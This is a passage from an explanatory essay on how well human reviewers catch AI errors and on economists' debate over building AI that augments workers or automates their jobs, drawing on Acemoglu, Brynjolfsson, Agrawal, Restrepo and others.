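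Doctorow's alternative would cost more than the present system. In a thread on AI in radiology, he imagines a hospital that keeps all its radiologists and uses AI for a second opinion. When the two disagree, the radiologist looks at the X-ray again. Patients get better readings, but each radiologist completes fewer. Doctorow is a polemicist, and his examples don't establish how many reviewers work as reverse centaurs, but they do give a reason to ask an employer whether the savings depend on reviewers having too little time.

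### What sceptics propose instead

Green wants to move the main check from the individual official to the institution. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, a government agency would have to show in writing that the decision suits an algorithm, that the algorithm is trustworthy, and that people can oversee it. The evidence on oversight would preferably come from experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners. Without such evidence, Green argues, everyone should assume that oversight won't work. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

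*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) made a similar proposal while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. For every high-risk use, testers would compare outcomes under human oversight with what would have happened without it. Walter also recommended telling overseers how their past decisions turned out. In an experiment he co-authored, such feedback improved people's decisions. Explaining the algorithm helped them spot its bias but did not improve their decisions on average.

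Sceptics differ on what should happen when oversight proves ineffective. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine calls for randomised trials and says that a system should not go into use in its current form if overseers can't prevent its biases. Walter would have the law limit or prohibit oversight in such cases, which could leave the system running with less human involvement. An employer who wants to cut review costs would much prefer Walter's remedy.

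Mitchell and colleagues propose redesigning the work around the overseer. Reviewers would record their own judgment before seeing the agent's, and the agent would ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgment. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate staff, bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it, and have staff regularly do the task without AI. Bainbridge had likewise suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift.

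The paper also recommends testing reviewers with planted errors. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. An employer would therefore need to plant errors sparingly and tell staff about the practice. Tracking reviewers' performance is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers might use the data for other purposes.

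### How far the argument reaches

Most of the failures that sceptics describe happened under poor conditions, such as misleading alarms, an unreliable system or an impossible workload. They are good evidence that organisations often set review up badly, but they don't prove that review must fail. Green himself says that how far better design could improve oversight is an open empirical question. Walter cites a 2020 study in which child welfare staff overruled many erroneous recommendations. Accident reports also give a one-sided picture, because the crashes that operators prevent are rarely reported. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers wrongly treat the variability of human performance as a liability, although procedures and automation would not work without it.

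A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still improve the result, so Bainbridge's "impossible task" is also too strong as a general claim. In an example from In-Mind, DocBot diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and doctors 80%. If their mistakes are independent, DocBot is right and the doctor wrong in 18 cases out of 100, and the reverse is true in eight. A doctor who always insists on her own diagnosis lowers accuracy to 80%, but one who could recognise those eight cases would raise it to 98%. Sceptics doubt that people can recognise them. That probably depends on the task, and it should be easier where the reviewer can look up the disputed fact.

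Removing the reviewer could also leave no check at all. Walter lists Green among researchers who would abandon human oversight, but Green explicitly rejects removing it and letting algorithms run alone. In the letter-writing office, three reviewers who catch six of the ten faulty drafts still keep six faulty letters a day from reaching customers. But comparing review with no review is fair only if the company would have used the AI anyway. If it bought the system because managers believed reviewers would catch the mistakes, the fair comparison is with the ten clerks who used to write the letters. If those clerks had sent out three faulty letters a day, customers would be worse off now, because four get past the reviewers.

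## The case for building AI to augment workers

The kind of AI the letter-writing company can buy partly determines whether it keeps ten clerks or three. Several economists argue that developers put too much effort into systems that do what people already do, and too little into systems that help people do more. On this view, three reviewers face a queue of 200 drafts because developers designed the AI to write letters. A different design might have helped all ten clerks take on harder cases.

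### The Turing Trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machine intelligence by whether a machine could imitate a person so well that nobody could tell their answers apart. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that researchers and companies have pursued imitation ever since, and that succeeding at it could make the economy richer while leaving most people with less power.

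Brynjolfsson's argument starts from bargaining power. An employer must pay well for knowledge it needs that only its workers have. Once software contains the same knowledge, a company can own it, copy it and do without the workers. Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could in principle share its wealth widely. But the trap is that people who were no longer needed for production would struggle to stop the technology's owners from changing the arrangement later. He compares this to free trade, whose supporters promised that the winners would compensate the losers, a promise the winners broke as they gained power.

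Political power depends less on being economically useful than this step assumes. Pensioners no longer work, yet many governments hesitate to cut their pensions.

Brynjolfsson argues that augmentation creates more value than imitation. In his example, the legendary inventor Daedalus automates all the work of ancient Greece, from herding sheep to repairing carts. The Greeks would have plenty of leisure, but nothing like modern living standards or health, because most of the value created since then comes from goods and services that did not exist at the time. The example assumes that the machines do only familiar work. If they could also invent and make new products, imitating people would no longer limit the economy to what the Greeks already had.

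The last step in the argument is that current incentives favour replacing workers. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know that the task is possible. Managers can give one task to a machine and measure the saving, and labour is usually their largest cost. American lawmakers strengthen the incentive by taxing labour more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains. A company with no employees may pay the same corporate tax as one that has a thousand employees and makes the same $1 billion profit, but it generates no payroll tax or income tax from staff.

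Brynjolfsson would tax the two companies more equally, subsidise training, and replace the Turing test with benchmarks for things that people cannot do alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) develop the last idea in *Position*. Machine learning researchers usually consider a problem solved when an AI system working alone beats people working alone. Kulveit and colleagues propose also testing people and AI together. In their example, programmers fix real software faults in four conditions: without AI, with AI in real time, with AI working separately, and with the AI on its own. The study would also test whether the programmers had become better at fixing faults unaided. Such tests cost more and take longer than automatic ones, and nobody yet knows how much they would change what companies build.

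### Five kinds of technological change

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise is the know-how for a particular task, and it earns good pay only if employers need it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job in three days, while a controller needs years of training.

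Acemoglu and colleagues then sort technologies by what they do to this value.

| Kind of change | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Division of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks better | An electrician switches from a hand tool to an electric cable stripper | Uncertain, because prices may fall | Unchanged |
| Capital-augmenting: machines do their existing tasks better | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Uncertain, for the same reason | Unchanged |
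| Automating: machines take over workers' tasks | A robot that installs cable | Falls | Shifts towards machines |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers take over experts' tasks | A finger sensor that lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen | Rises for newcomers, may fall for the experts | Shifts between groups of workers |
| New task-creating: people get work that did not exist before | Fibre-optic networks that electricians must learn to install | Rises | Shifts towards people |

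The name "labour-augmenting" is misleading, because such a tool improves workers' performance but does not necessarily raise demand for their labour. Suppose an electrician wires four rooms a day at $100 each, and a better tool lets her wire six. If competition lowers the price to $80 a room, her daily revenue rises from $400 to $480. If it lowers the price to $60, her revenue falls to $360.

Automation lowers demand for the workers who used to do the task and can make their training worthless. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the difference between automating work and augmenting it with Hollywood screenwriters, who welcomed word processors but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Word processors saved them typing, whereas AI threatened to devalue their skill at crafting stories, which is what studios pay them for.

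Acemoglu and colleagues consider new tasks the only kind of change that is unambiguously good for workers, because these tasks require new expertise and nobody already holds the jobs. They also use new tasks to explain why two centuries of automation haven't driven workers' share of income towards zero. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century, but wages eventually recovered as railways, new manufacturing industries and offices created skilled work.

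That recovery came too late for many weavers, and new work may also go to people other than those who lost their jobs. In the United States after 1980, automation mostly removed factory and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree. Some new jobs also need little expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery. Acemoglu and colleagues describe these as closer to "more work" than to "new work" because so many people could do them. The word "unambiguously" therefore applies only to new tasks that need scarce expertise.

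### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

To show that design matters, Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft maintenance workers. About 161,000 Americans did this work in 2024, earning a median of $79,000. They need vocational training and must either pass federal exams or work under a certified mechanic.

The Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide a person through each aircraft inspection and repair. The person only needs to be able to use basic tools and follow directions. Mechanics' pay falls even if airlines hire more of them, as pay fell for inventory clerks when computers took over their skilled work. Experienced mechanics lose most of their advantage over beginners, but beginners may earn more than in the jobs they would otherwise have taken. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this with ride-hailing apps, which let people drive for a living without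 knowing the streets. The number of drivers in the United States grew, and their average earnings fell from 67% of the economy-wide average in 2000 to 55% in 2018.

The Assistant leaves the diagnosis to a trained mechanic. The mechanic uploads photographs, measurements and notes, and the Assistant suggests tests and procedures, fills in the paperwork and creates practice cases. Mechanics become more skilled and can deal with rarer faults, which should raise pay, especially for juniors. Seniors also gain new abilities, but more juniors can compete for their work, so senior pay could rise or fall. The Assistant is therefore partly an expertise-levelling tool. Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, sees a contradiction in the definition of pro-worker AI, because expanding workers' capabilities usually makes expertise less scarce.

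The third tool, Liftoff, trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft and helps them on the job. They move into a growing industry that has almost no established workers to undercut. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that such cases are rare, and that a later version of the tool could bring in competitors for today's trainees. The example also assumes much of its result. The mechanics gain because the spaceflight industry is growing, and the software only helps them enter it.

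In the letter-writing office, a system that drafts every letter for approval resembles the Automator. A system that finds the customer's history and the relevant policy, while the clerk decides what to offer, is closer to the Assistant. A Liftoff is harder to think of. If AI trained the clerks to settle disputes that used to go to the company's lawyers, the clerks would gain a new career but would also compete with the lawyers.

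Acemoglu and colleagues also describe tools already in use. Schneider Electric has one that helps engineers and electricians find faults, and it reportedly halves the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. There are no data on pay. In China, a delivery platform gave couriers with hearing impairments a chatbot that converts between speech and text, to help them talk to customers. These couriers had received worse reviews than others, but they performed better than others after getting the chatbot. This is the clearest success, perhaps because the tool supplied the one ability the couriers lacked and left the rest of the job unchanged.

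Two other examples make it doubtful that anyone can identify pro-worker AI from the software alone. Empowerment Companion guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results with a camera. Amazon Flex manages delivery drivers through an app. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two use much the same technology, and say the difference is that one employer wants to support workers' independence and the other wants to control them. They can't predict which use will prevail. An employer could therefore buy a tool meant to augment workers and use it for surveillance.

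### Why companies might not build these tools

Tools that make workers more productive should also make their employers richer, but Acemoglu and colleagues argue that companies may neglect them because managers care more about the owners' share of income than about total output. Suppose a company's staff produce $100 million of value a year and receive $60 million, because the company depends on their special knowledge. Automation makes them replaceable, which cuts output to $95 million and pay to $45 million but raises the owners' share from $40 million to $50 million. Managers in conflict with a union may have a similar motive.

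Developers then build what these buyers want. The leading AI companies already know how to make and sell automation, and start-ups that hope to sell to them have reason to do the same. Many researchers also want to build artificial general intelligence, which Acemoglu and colleagues define as machines that exceed all human capabilities, and anyone who expects such machines within a few years will see little point in building a tool for mechanics.

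The evidence that this has distorted the market is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo finding that companies aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. But they say no authoritative estimates exist of the overall balance between automation and pro-worker AI, and they rely on anecdotes and informal judgment. They also allow that pro-worker tools may be less profitable or not yet ready, in which case the market might correct itself. In the abstract of the Brookings version of their paper, they write that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, but in the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they write only that these failures "may lead to underinvestment".

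### Policies for pro-worker AI

The most practical of the nine proposals by Acemoglu and colleagues is for the government to use its power as a customer. Public insurance pays for 43% of American health spending, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Agencies could buy AI that supports nurses and teachers, and pay for care that nurses provide with its help. Electronic health records are a precedent for influence on this scale. After a 2009 law introduced financial incentives and penalties, the share of US hospitals with these records rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. This shows that governments can spread a technology quickly, but not that they can pick one that raises the value of workers' skills.

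A second proposal is to give governments their own AI experts, whom they would need in order to make such choices. Governments could also fund research on how people and AI work together, and award some of the money through competitions.

Other proposals address incentives more directly. Taxing hiring and software purchases equally would remove one reason to automate, though the estimate of the imbalance that Acemoglu and colleagues cite dates from 2020. Stricter antitrust enforcement could help developers with other business models compete. Giving workers and unions a say in how employers use AI might restrain managers who want to make staff replaceable.

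The last two proposals would have opposite effects on the scarcity of expertise. One would protect scarce expertise by giving workers more control over AI systems trained on their work, so that a company could not freely use its best mechanics' work to train a system that replaces them. The other would loosen occupational licensing so that, for example, nurses with good tools could do some of a doctor's work. That would help the nurses and probably the patients, but by the paper's own test it would hurt doctors, because their expertise would become less scarce.

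### Whether a collaborator can afford to be wrong

The hope for pro-worker AI rests on an argument by Acemoglu and colleagues that a tool must be nearly flawless to automate work, but can be far from perfect and still help people do it. Nobody would accept a spreadsheet that invented numbers, whereas a stethoscope helps a doctor and a laser level helps a builder without being perfect. Because today's AI makes mistakes, they expect it to be more useful for helping workers than for automating their work.

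Automation does not always need to be near-perfect to replace workers. Autor and Manyika (2025) point out in *A Better Way to Think About AI* that shops and airlines use self-checkout tills and automated phone agents that are no better than people. Employers tolerate mistakes if the system is cheap and customers bear much of the burden. An office that automates letter-writing might accept ten faulty letters a day if it saved more on wages than it lost through refunds and departing customers. Near-perfection matters most where mistakes are dangerous or expensive, as in aircraft maintenance.

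The stethoscope is also a poor comparison for an AI that gives advice, because a stethoscope passes on a sound and leaves the conclusion to the doctor. A laser level does give an answer, but a builder would throw away one that gave a crooked line one time in ten without warning.

To improve on an AI assistant's advice, a worker must reject wrong advice without also rejecting too much of the right advice. Suppose an AI assistant identifies the right fault in 85 of 100 aircraft, and a mechanic working alone would find it in 80. She overrules 60% of the wrong advice and 10% of the right advice, and whenever she rejects wrong advice she finds the true fault. She then keeps 76.5 of the 85 correct diagnoses and corrects nine of the 15 wrong ones. Her total is 85.5, barely more than the 85 she would get by following the assistant's advice every time. If she overruled 20% of the right advice, her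 total would fall to 77, and she would do better without the tool.

The mechanic improves on the AI only if the ratio of her detection rate to her false alarm rate is greater than the ratio of the AI's right answers to its wrong ones. Here, she must be almost six times as likely to overrule a wrong diagnosis as a right one. In practice the requirement is stricter, because she won't always find the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one.

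If she can't tell good advice from bad at all, her best policy is to follow it every time. The fallible tool still helps the airline by raising correct diagnoses from 80 to 85. But her expertise no longer contributes anything, so the Assistant affects her pay the same way the Automator does. Acemoglu and colleagues' claim holds for usefulness, but a useful tool isn't necessarily pro-worker.

Autor and Manyika describe a case of this problem in radiology. CheXpert, an AI tool that reads chest X-rays, outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists in an experiment. Yet radiologists often overrode its confident predictions and followed its uncertain ones. Autor and Manyika write that the radiologists' accuracy declined, although the researchers they quote say only that access to the tool did not improve performance on average. Autor and Manyika blame the tool's design, since CheXpert had no access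 to patients' histories and radiologists could not discuss disagreements with it.

Autor and Manyika offer the pilot's head-up display as a better model for AI than automatic landing. It projects speed, altitude and direction into the pilot's line of sight but leaves the flying to the pilot, who stays in practice and doesn't have to take over suddenly if the display fails. They report that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres with these displays than with automatic landing. An AI that showed a mechanic similar past faults, with the evidence for each, would follow the same principle.

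Better displays of confidence may not be enough. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, a mathematical paper from 2024, considers people and AI systems whose stated probabilities are accurate, so that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. It proves that any rule for combining these probabilities into a yes-or-no answer does worse than even the less accurate party in some situations, unless the rule always follows the same party except when another is completely certain. Good collaboration therefore needs additional information, such as knowledge of where each party tends to fail, or what a mechanic learns by looking at the engine again.

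Beginners are least likely to have such knowledge. Autor and Manyika note that novices struggle to spot false statements, and that checking every suggestion can use up the time saved. This is a problem for the Assistant because the junior mechanics who stand to gain the most from its advice on difficult repairs are also the least able to notice when that advice is wrong.

### When the AI becomes more reliable

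Better AI gives fewer wrong answers but also raises the standard for overruling it. If the Assistant is right in 99 cases out of 100, the mechanic must be more than 99 times as likely to reject bad advice as good advice for most of the rejected advice to be bad. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found a more accurate AI can make a team less effective, because people find the AI harder to predict.

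*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model of people who misjudge how much their information overlaps with the AI's. For example, a mechanic might take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation when both relied on the same faulty sensor. In the model, once the AI is capable enough, it always does better alone than the person does with or without its help. This happens as soon as the AI is more capable than the person if the overlap is severe, but only once it is better by some margin if the overlap is moderate. The result depends on the misjudgment, so training that corrected it could keep the person and AI together ahead of the AI alone for longer.

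Collaboration can also remain useful for a time after machines outperform people. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes eight chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008 that were open to people, programs and mixed teams. Mixed teams consistently came first, although the programs were already better than any human player. The players said it helped to know the relative strengths of their programs. These results are almost twenty years old, and chess programs have improved greatly since then.

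Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI that can replace most experts a distant prospect, and Autor and Manyika wrote in August 2025 that it would probably not arrive for most of the next decade. Their case for collaboration depends heavily on this forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the Assistant could become the Automator without being redesigned, because airlines would have less and less reason to pay for a mechanic who can judge its advice. The mechanic would still be useful when she had information the AI lacked, such as a pilot's remark about a strange noise. The rule that uncertified mechanics must work under a certified one would also protect some jobs, unless the government relaxed it as part of loosening licensing requirements.

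## The case against choosing augmentation over automation

Some economists doubt that steering developers towards tools like the Assistant is the best way to help workers. In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) share the aim of better work for more people, but argue that automating tasks can often achieve it. Some AI developers think the attempt to steer development is bound to fail. The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants AI to do every job, argue that full automation offers far larger gains than any tool for workers and that competition will bring it about anyway.

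### Automating a scarce skill

When a job requires a rare skill, most people can't do it. If AI supplies the skill, the people who had it lose their advantage, but many others can now do the rest of the job. Agrawal and colleagues adapt a model by Acemoglu to show how this could raise workers' total income.

In the model, a job has two tasks and needs an hour of each. Task 1 takes a scarce skill, while anyone can do task 2. Suppose, for illustration, that a finished job sells for £100, each worker has two hours to sell, and anyone can earn £30 an hour elsewhere. A skilled worker finishes one job in her two hours. She earns between £60, which she could get elsewhere, and £100, depending on how scarce skilled workers are. An unskilled worker is so slow at task 1 that no firm hires him. A firm could give him task 2 and leave task 1 to a skilled worker, but in this model coordinating two people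 costs more than it gains.

Now suppose AI does task 1, and each worker spends both hours on task 2. That would be enough for two jobs, but suppose separating the tasks wastes 40% of the output. The worker then finishes 1.2 jobs, worth £120. If the AI costs £25 per job, or £30 for 1.2 jobs, £90 is left. Firms can now hire unskilled workers too, so they compete for workers until pay reaches £90. The unskilled worker gains £30. The skilled worker loses £10 if she used to earn the full £100, and gains if she used to earn less than £90.

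With one skilled and two unskilled workers, total income rises from at most £220 to £270. Agrawal and colleagues compare only the wages paid within the industry, which rise from at most £100 to £270, so they leave out the £60 that each unskilled worker was already earning elsewhere.

The result depends on there being unskilled workers to let in. If every worker already has the skill, the AI offers £90 in place of up to £100. Firms may then leave the AI unused but still cite it in pay negotiations, which weakens the workers' position. Agrawal and colleagues equate this case, in which there are no unskilled workers, with Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap.

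The example also assumes that people keep task 2 and that customers buy the extra output without a fall in price, and these assumptions matter as much. The three workers finish 3.6 jobs where the skilled worker used to finish one. A letter-writing office with only 200 letters to send has no use for that much extra output.

### Who gained from digital maps

The paper's clearest example is London's taxi drivers. Since 1865 they have had to pass a test of the city's streets called the Knowledge, for which most study three to four years. Finding the route is task 1 and driving is task 2. Anyone can now get the route free on a phone, and Uber and Lyft combined digital maps with a way to find passengers, so almost anyone with a car could compete.

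The taxi drivers lost out, and Agrawal and colleagues cite evidence that the drivers' wages fell. The gains went to people who could drive but had never learned the streets. In the United States, about 200,000 people were professional taxi or limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many drove for Uber alone. These figures count people, not hours worked or money earned.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson use the same industry as a warning, because American drivers' average earnings fell relative to everyone else's as the number of drivers grew. Both accounts could be right, since people who join from lower-paid jobs can pull down drivers' average pay even if they all earn more than before. Settling the matter would require knowing what the new drivers would otherwise have earned.

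A driver who spent four years on the Knowledge received none of what the newcomers gained. This is the most direct reply to Agrawal and colleagues, because the losers and the winners are different people and nothing in the model compensates the losers. Agrawal and colleagues accept that some workers lose, but argue that inequality falls if the losers were well paid and the winners were not.

Medicine would fit that description. In 2021, the United States had 3 million jobs for registered nurses and about 760,000 for physicians and surgeons, whose median pay was above $200,000. Diagnosis is the skill that most sets doctors apart. If AI could diagnose patients and the law allowed it, nurses could take on more of a doctor's work.

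The letter-writing office fits less well. Agrawal and colleagues mention a British landscaper with poor literacy whose mentor used AI to turn his clumsy message into a polite email to a customer. People like him could now apply for the clerks' jobs, but the clerks were never highly paid, and the company is looking for fewer of them.

The supplier of the AI might also keep the gains. In the example with prices, a supplier without competitors could raise its charge from £25 to almost £50 per job. Each worker would then keep little more than the £60 available elsewhere. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether AI companies will have that much market power.

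### Tools that helped the people already ahead

They also argue that augmenting tools can widen inequality. Computers and the internet did things no person could do, which is what Brynjolfsson wants from AI, but they mostly helped educated people, who were good at interpreting information and acting on it. In the United States, high-paid and low-paid work expanded while jobs in the middle disappeared.

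This evidence is weaker than it looks. Computers also took over routine bookkeeping and clerical work, so automation may have caused the loss of jobs in the middle. Agrawal and colleagues admit that technologies are hard to classify as augmenting or automating, and they decline to take a strong stand on which are which.

AI tools can be hard to classify as automation or augmentation, which supports the case against favouring augmentation. In one call centre, AI suggested replies to staff who were solving customers' software problems. The staff could ignore the suggestions, so the tool looks like augmentation. But the AI was working out the right answer, as the best staff already did, and the newest and least productive staff gained most. A developer's intention to automate or augment would have been a poor guide to who benefited.

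Agrawal and colleagues do not object to steering AI, but they disagree with Brynjolfsson's advice to stop using human performance as the target. They suggest that developers look for skills that earn unusually high incomes and build machines that let many more people benefit from those skills. Acemoglu and colleagues come closer to this view, since they also describe tools that let less expert workers do experts' tasks, but they see it as a drawback that experts become less scarce.

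### Mechanize's argument for full automation

Proponents of full automation expect AI to leave almost no tasks to people, so their argument does not rely on the tasks that remain. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) calls the decision between automating jobs and assisting workers a "false choice".

The founders of Mechanize, who wrote the essay, call full automation inevitable, and their company stands to profit if AI developers pursue it. The company's launch announcement, quoted by thezvi in *You Better Mechanize*, describes its products as virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data for "the full automation of the economy". The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

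Barnett and colleagues argue that a cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so the number of cleaners limits the number of clean rooms. A thousand robots, by contrast, could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Barnett and colleagues apply this reasoning to virtually every job, but in the short run they expect AI to augment workers because its abilities are limited. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* likewise predicts that AI will soon write the vast majority of code, but that most engineering jobs won't vanish immediately.

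The claim that nobody can prevent full automation rests on history. Inventions tend to appear once the discoveries they depend on have been made, often in two places at once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Governments have also struggled to restrict technologies that have no good substitute. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s, whereas nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas could replace it. On this view, a country that refused advanced AI would quickly fall behind.

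Hall and Héroult's independent invention of the same aluminum smelting process is good evidence that somebody will build AI that can automate a job once it is possible, but poorer evidence about how employers will use it. Taxes, licensing rules and liability affect that decision, and governments can change them without banning an invention.

The essay also omits the cost of running the machines. The thousand robots are better than a thousand cleaners only if they cost less to buy, power and repair. Barnett and colleagues also don't discuss work that customers want a person to do. Many patients might want a person to sit with them before an operation, even though few hotel guests care who cleaned their room. Finally, the essay promises that full automation will bring medical cures and material abundance, but it doesn't explain how people who no longer earn wages would get their share.

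### Work when computing power is plentiful

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, treats computing costs much more carefully. Restrepo is a Yale economist who has sat on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic since May 2025. He works out what would follow from two premises, and does not campaign for full automation. The first premise is artificial general intelligence, by which he means knowing how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. The second is that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit.

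Restrepo then divides work by whether the economy can grow without more of it. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, must expand with the economy or its price will rise sharply. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows. He suggests that crafts, hospitality, literature and customer support may be supplementary, a group that would include the letter-writing office.

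In Restrepo's model, AI eventually takes on all bottleneck work. Suppose AI runs every part of a power station except a safety check that only people carry out. More computing power improves everything else, but the station can't produce more electricity than the checks allow. The checks become more and more valuable, until it is worth using computing power for them too. A law that required a person's approval for every output would deliberately preserve such a bottleneck, so in the model its cost would grow with the economy.

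People may keep some supplementary work that machines could do, because people do it for less than the computing power would cost. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo argues most human work won't be automated, but he claims only that much of today's work "may never be automated".

The same comparison limits pay. Suppose it takes 10 units of computing power to do what one worker does in a year, and each unit adds $5,000 to output. No employer would pay the worker more than $50,000. If there are 100 such workers and 1,000 units of computing power, total output is $10 million and the workers receive half. When computing power grows to 99,000 units, output rises to $500 million. The workers still earn $50,000 each, but their combined pay is now 1% of the total. As computing power keeps growing, their share approaches zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computers.

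Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers' total pay would not fall below its level before artificial general intelligence. A group of workers could withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so in a competitive economy their work must be worth at least that much outside the zone. This argument fails if workers in the zone would have to compete with AI companies for land or energy. The finding also applies only to total pay, so some workers could lose a great deal.

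How workers fare during the transition depends on what limits automation. If computing power is the scarce factor, employers automate each task gradually and people have time to move to other work. If the scarce factor is knowing how to automate, each breakthrough takes effect at once, and workers whose last remaining task is automated suffer a sudden pay cut.

Restrepo treats the human touch as something AI can reproduce with extra computing. He imagines an AI therapist that never tires, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human one. This is a fair question for a patient who wants relief from anxiety. The argument is less convincing when the person is part of what the customer is buying, as at a live concert. Restrepo thinks such work may stay with people, but only because copying it would take so much computing. If some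 customers would refuse a perfect copy at any price, one of his two premises fails for that work, and the ceiling on its pay no longer holds.

The model also rules out one of the main objections to automation, that firms may automate too much, because it assumes a competitive economy that always arranges work to produce as much as possible. Real firms may automate to weaken their workers' bargaining position or because taxes favour machines, as the advocates of augmentation argue, and Agrawal and colleagues also mention the unequal taxes. If these distortions are large, competition for profit may lead to full automation where it isn't the most productive choice. Barnett and colleagues treat what is profitable and what is best for society as if they were the same.

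### Paying for the last points of accuracy

In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note that the chapter's striking predictions concern a world with abundant computing resources. Neil Thompson also co-wrote the 2026 cost model by Li and colleagues, which deals with more ordinary budgets. That model supports another argument against full automation, which is that the last improvements in accuracy can cost more than keeping a person.

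In the model, a firm chooses the level of AI accuracy that minimizes its total cost, which is the cost of the AI plus the pay for the work left to people. Suppose a factory pays $100,000 a year for people to inspect parts by eye. A system that saves 90% of their time costs $45,000, and one accurate enough to replace them entirely costs $150,000. The factory would choose the cheaper system over full automation, because its total cost would be $55,000, including $10,000 for the remaining human inspection.

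Li and colleagues use the amount of uncertainty AI removes to measure the work it saves. If a part could have any of 16 equally likely faults, an inspector needs four yes-or-no questions to identify the fault. If AI narrows the list to two, she needs one question, so the AI has saved three-quarters of her effort. Full automation means the AI makes no more mistakes than workers typically do.

To find out how much accuracy costs, researchers trained image-recognition systems with 80 combinations of difficulty, data and size. They also surveyed 3,778 people about the error rates in jobs they knew, and applied their cost model to 420 visual tasks in the American economy. When each firm has to develop its own system, only 10.8% of the pay for visual work that AI could do goes to work worth automating, and people are cheaper for the rest. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of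 the 10.8% and full automation for 2.4.

Full automation can become the cheaper choice when firms share a system, which weakens this support for keeping people. If 20 factories split the cost of the $150,000 system, each pays $7,500 and needs no inspectors. With the less accurate system, each would pay $2,250 for the system and $10,000 for the remaining inspection, or $12,250 in total. The example leaves out running costs, which sharing does not reduce. Li and colleagues find that if one system could serve the whole economy, 99.6% of the pay would be worth automating, and 95.8% would go to full automation.

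They conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome, but their figures support this only where firms can't share the cost of development. They regard economy-wide sharing as an upper limit. Yet even if firms shared systems only within narrow industry groups, work accounting for 96.7% of the pay would be worth automating. At that scale, the systems that automate only partly do 93.4% of the visual work on average, leaving a person about four minutes of it in every hour.

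The letter-writing office is probably closer to the shared case, because companies already sell large language models as shared services, though the cost of adapting a model to the company's own policies wouldn't be shared. Drafting letters is more open-ended than sorting images, which could make high accuracy more expensive. The visual work worth automating accounts for less than 4% of American pay, because most work isn't visual.

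The model leaves out the time that human oversight takes when people have to search for the AI's mistakes. In the model, people deal only with what the AI left uncertain, as when the inspector chooses between the last two faults. But a clerk who reviews a letter usually has to read all of it, including the parts the AI got right, because nothing marks the mistakes. Partial automation would then save less than the model predicts, and an employer might respond by keeping more of the work with people or by dropping the review.

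### Where the two sides disagree

Advocates of augmentation and full automation disagree less about the near future than you would expect from their slogans. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to assist workers for a time, and Acemoglu and colleagues' argument depends on that time being long. The two groups differ on whether governments can influence what companies build in the meantime, and whether it would be worth delaying full automation to keep workers' skills valuable.

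Agrawal and colleagues disagree with the advocates of pro-worker AI about whose gains count. Both groups could support a diagnostic tool for nurses. They would be more likely to disagree about the Automator, which Acemoglu and colleagues fault for devaluing aircraft mechanics' training. Agrawal and colleagues would first ask how many people it lets into the trade and what those people earned before.

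In Restrepo's model, no choice of tools can keep wages growing with the economy. He suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Either arrangement would have to survive the loss of bargaining power that Brynjolfsson warns of.

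## Do reviewers catch AI errors?

Researchers have tested reviewers by giving them AI output with known errors and recording how much of it they accept. In such experiments in medicine, doctors followed wrong advice between a quarter and four-fifths of the time, depending on their experience, the task and how the AI presented its answer. Most of the experiments used AI models from 2023 or 2024. Newer models may make different mistakes, but people's reactions to a confident wrong answer have probably changed less.

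### Hiring and lending advice in Italy and Germany

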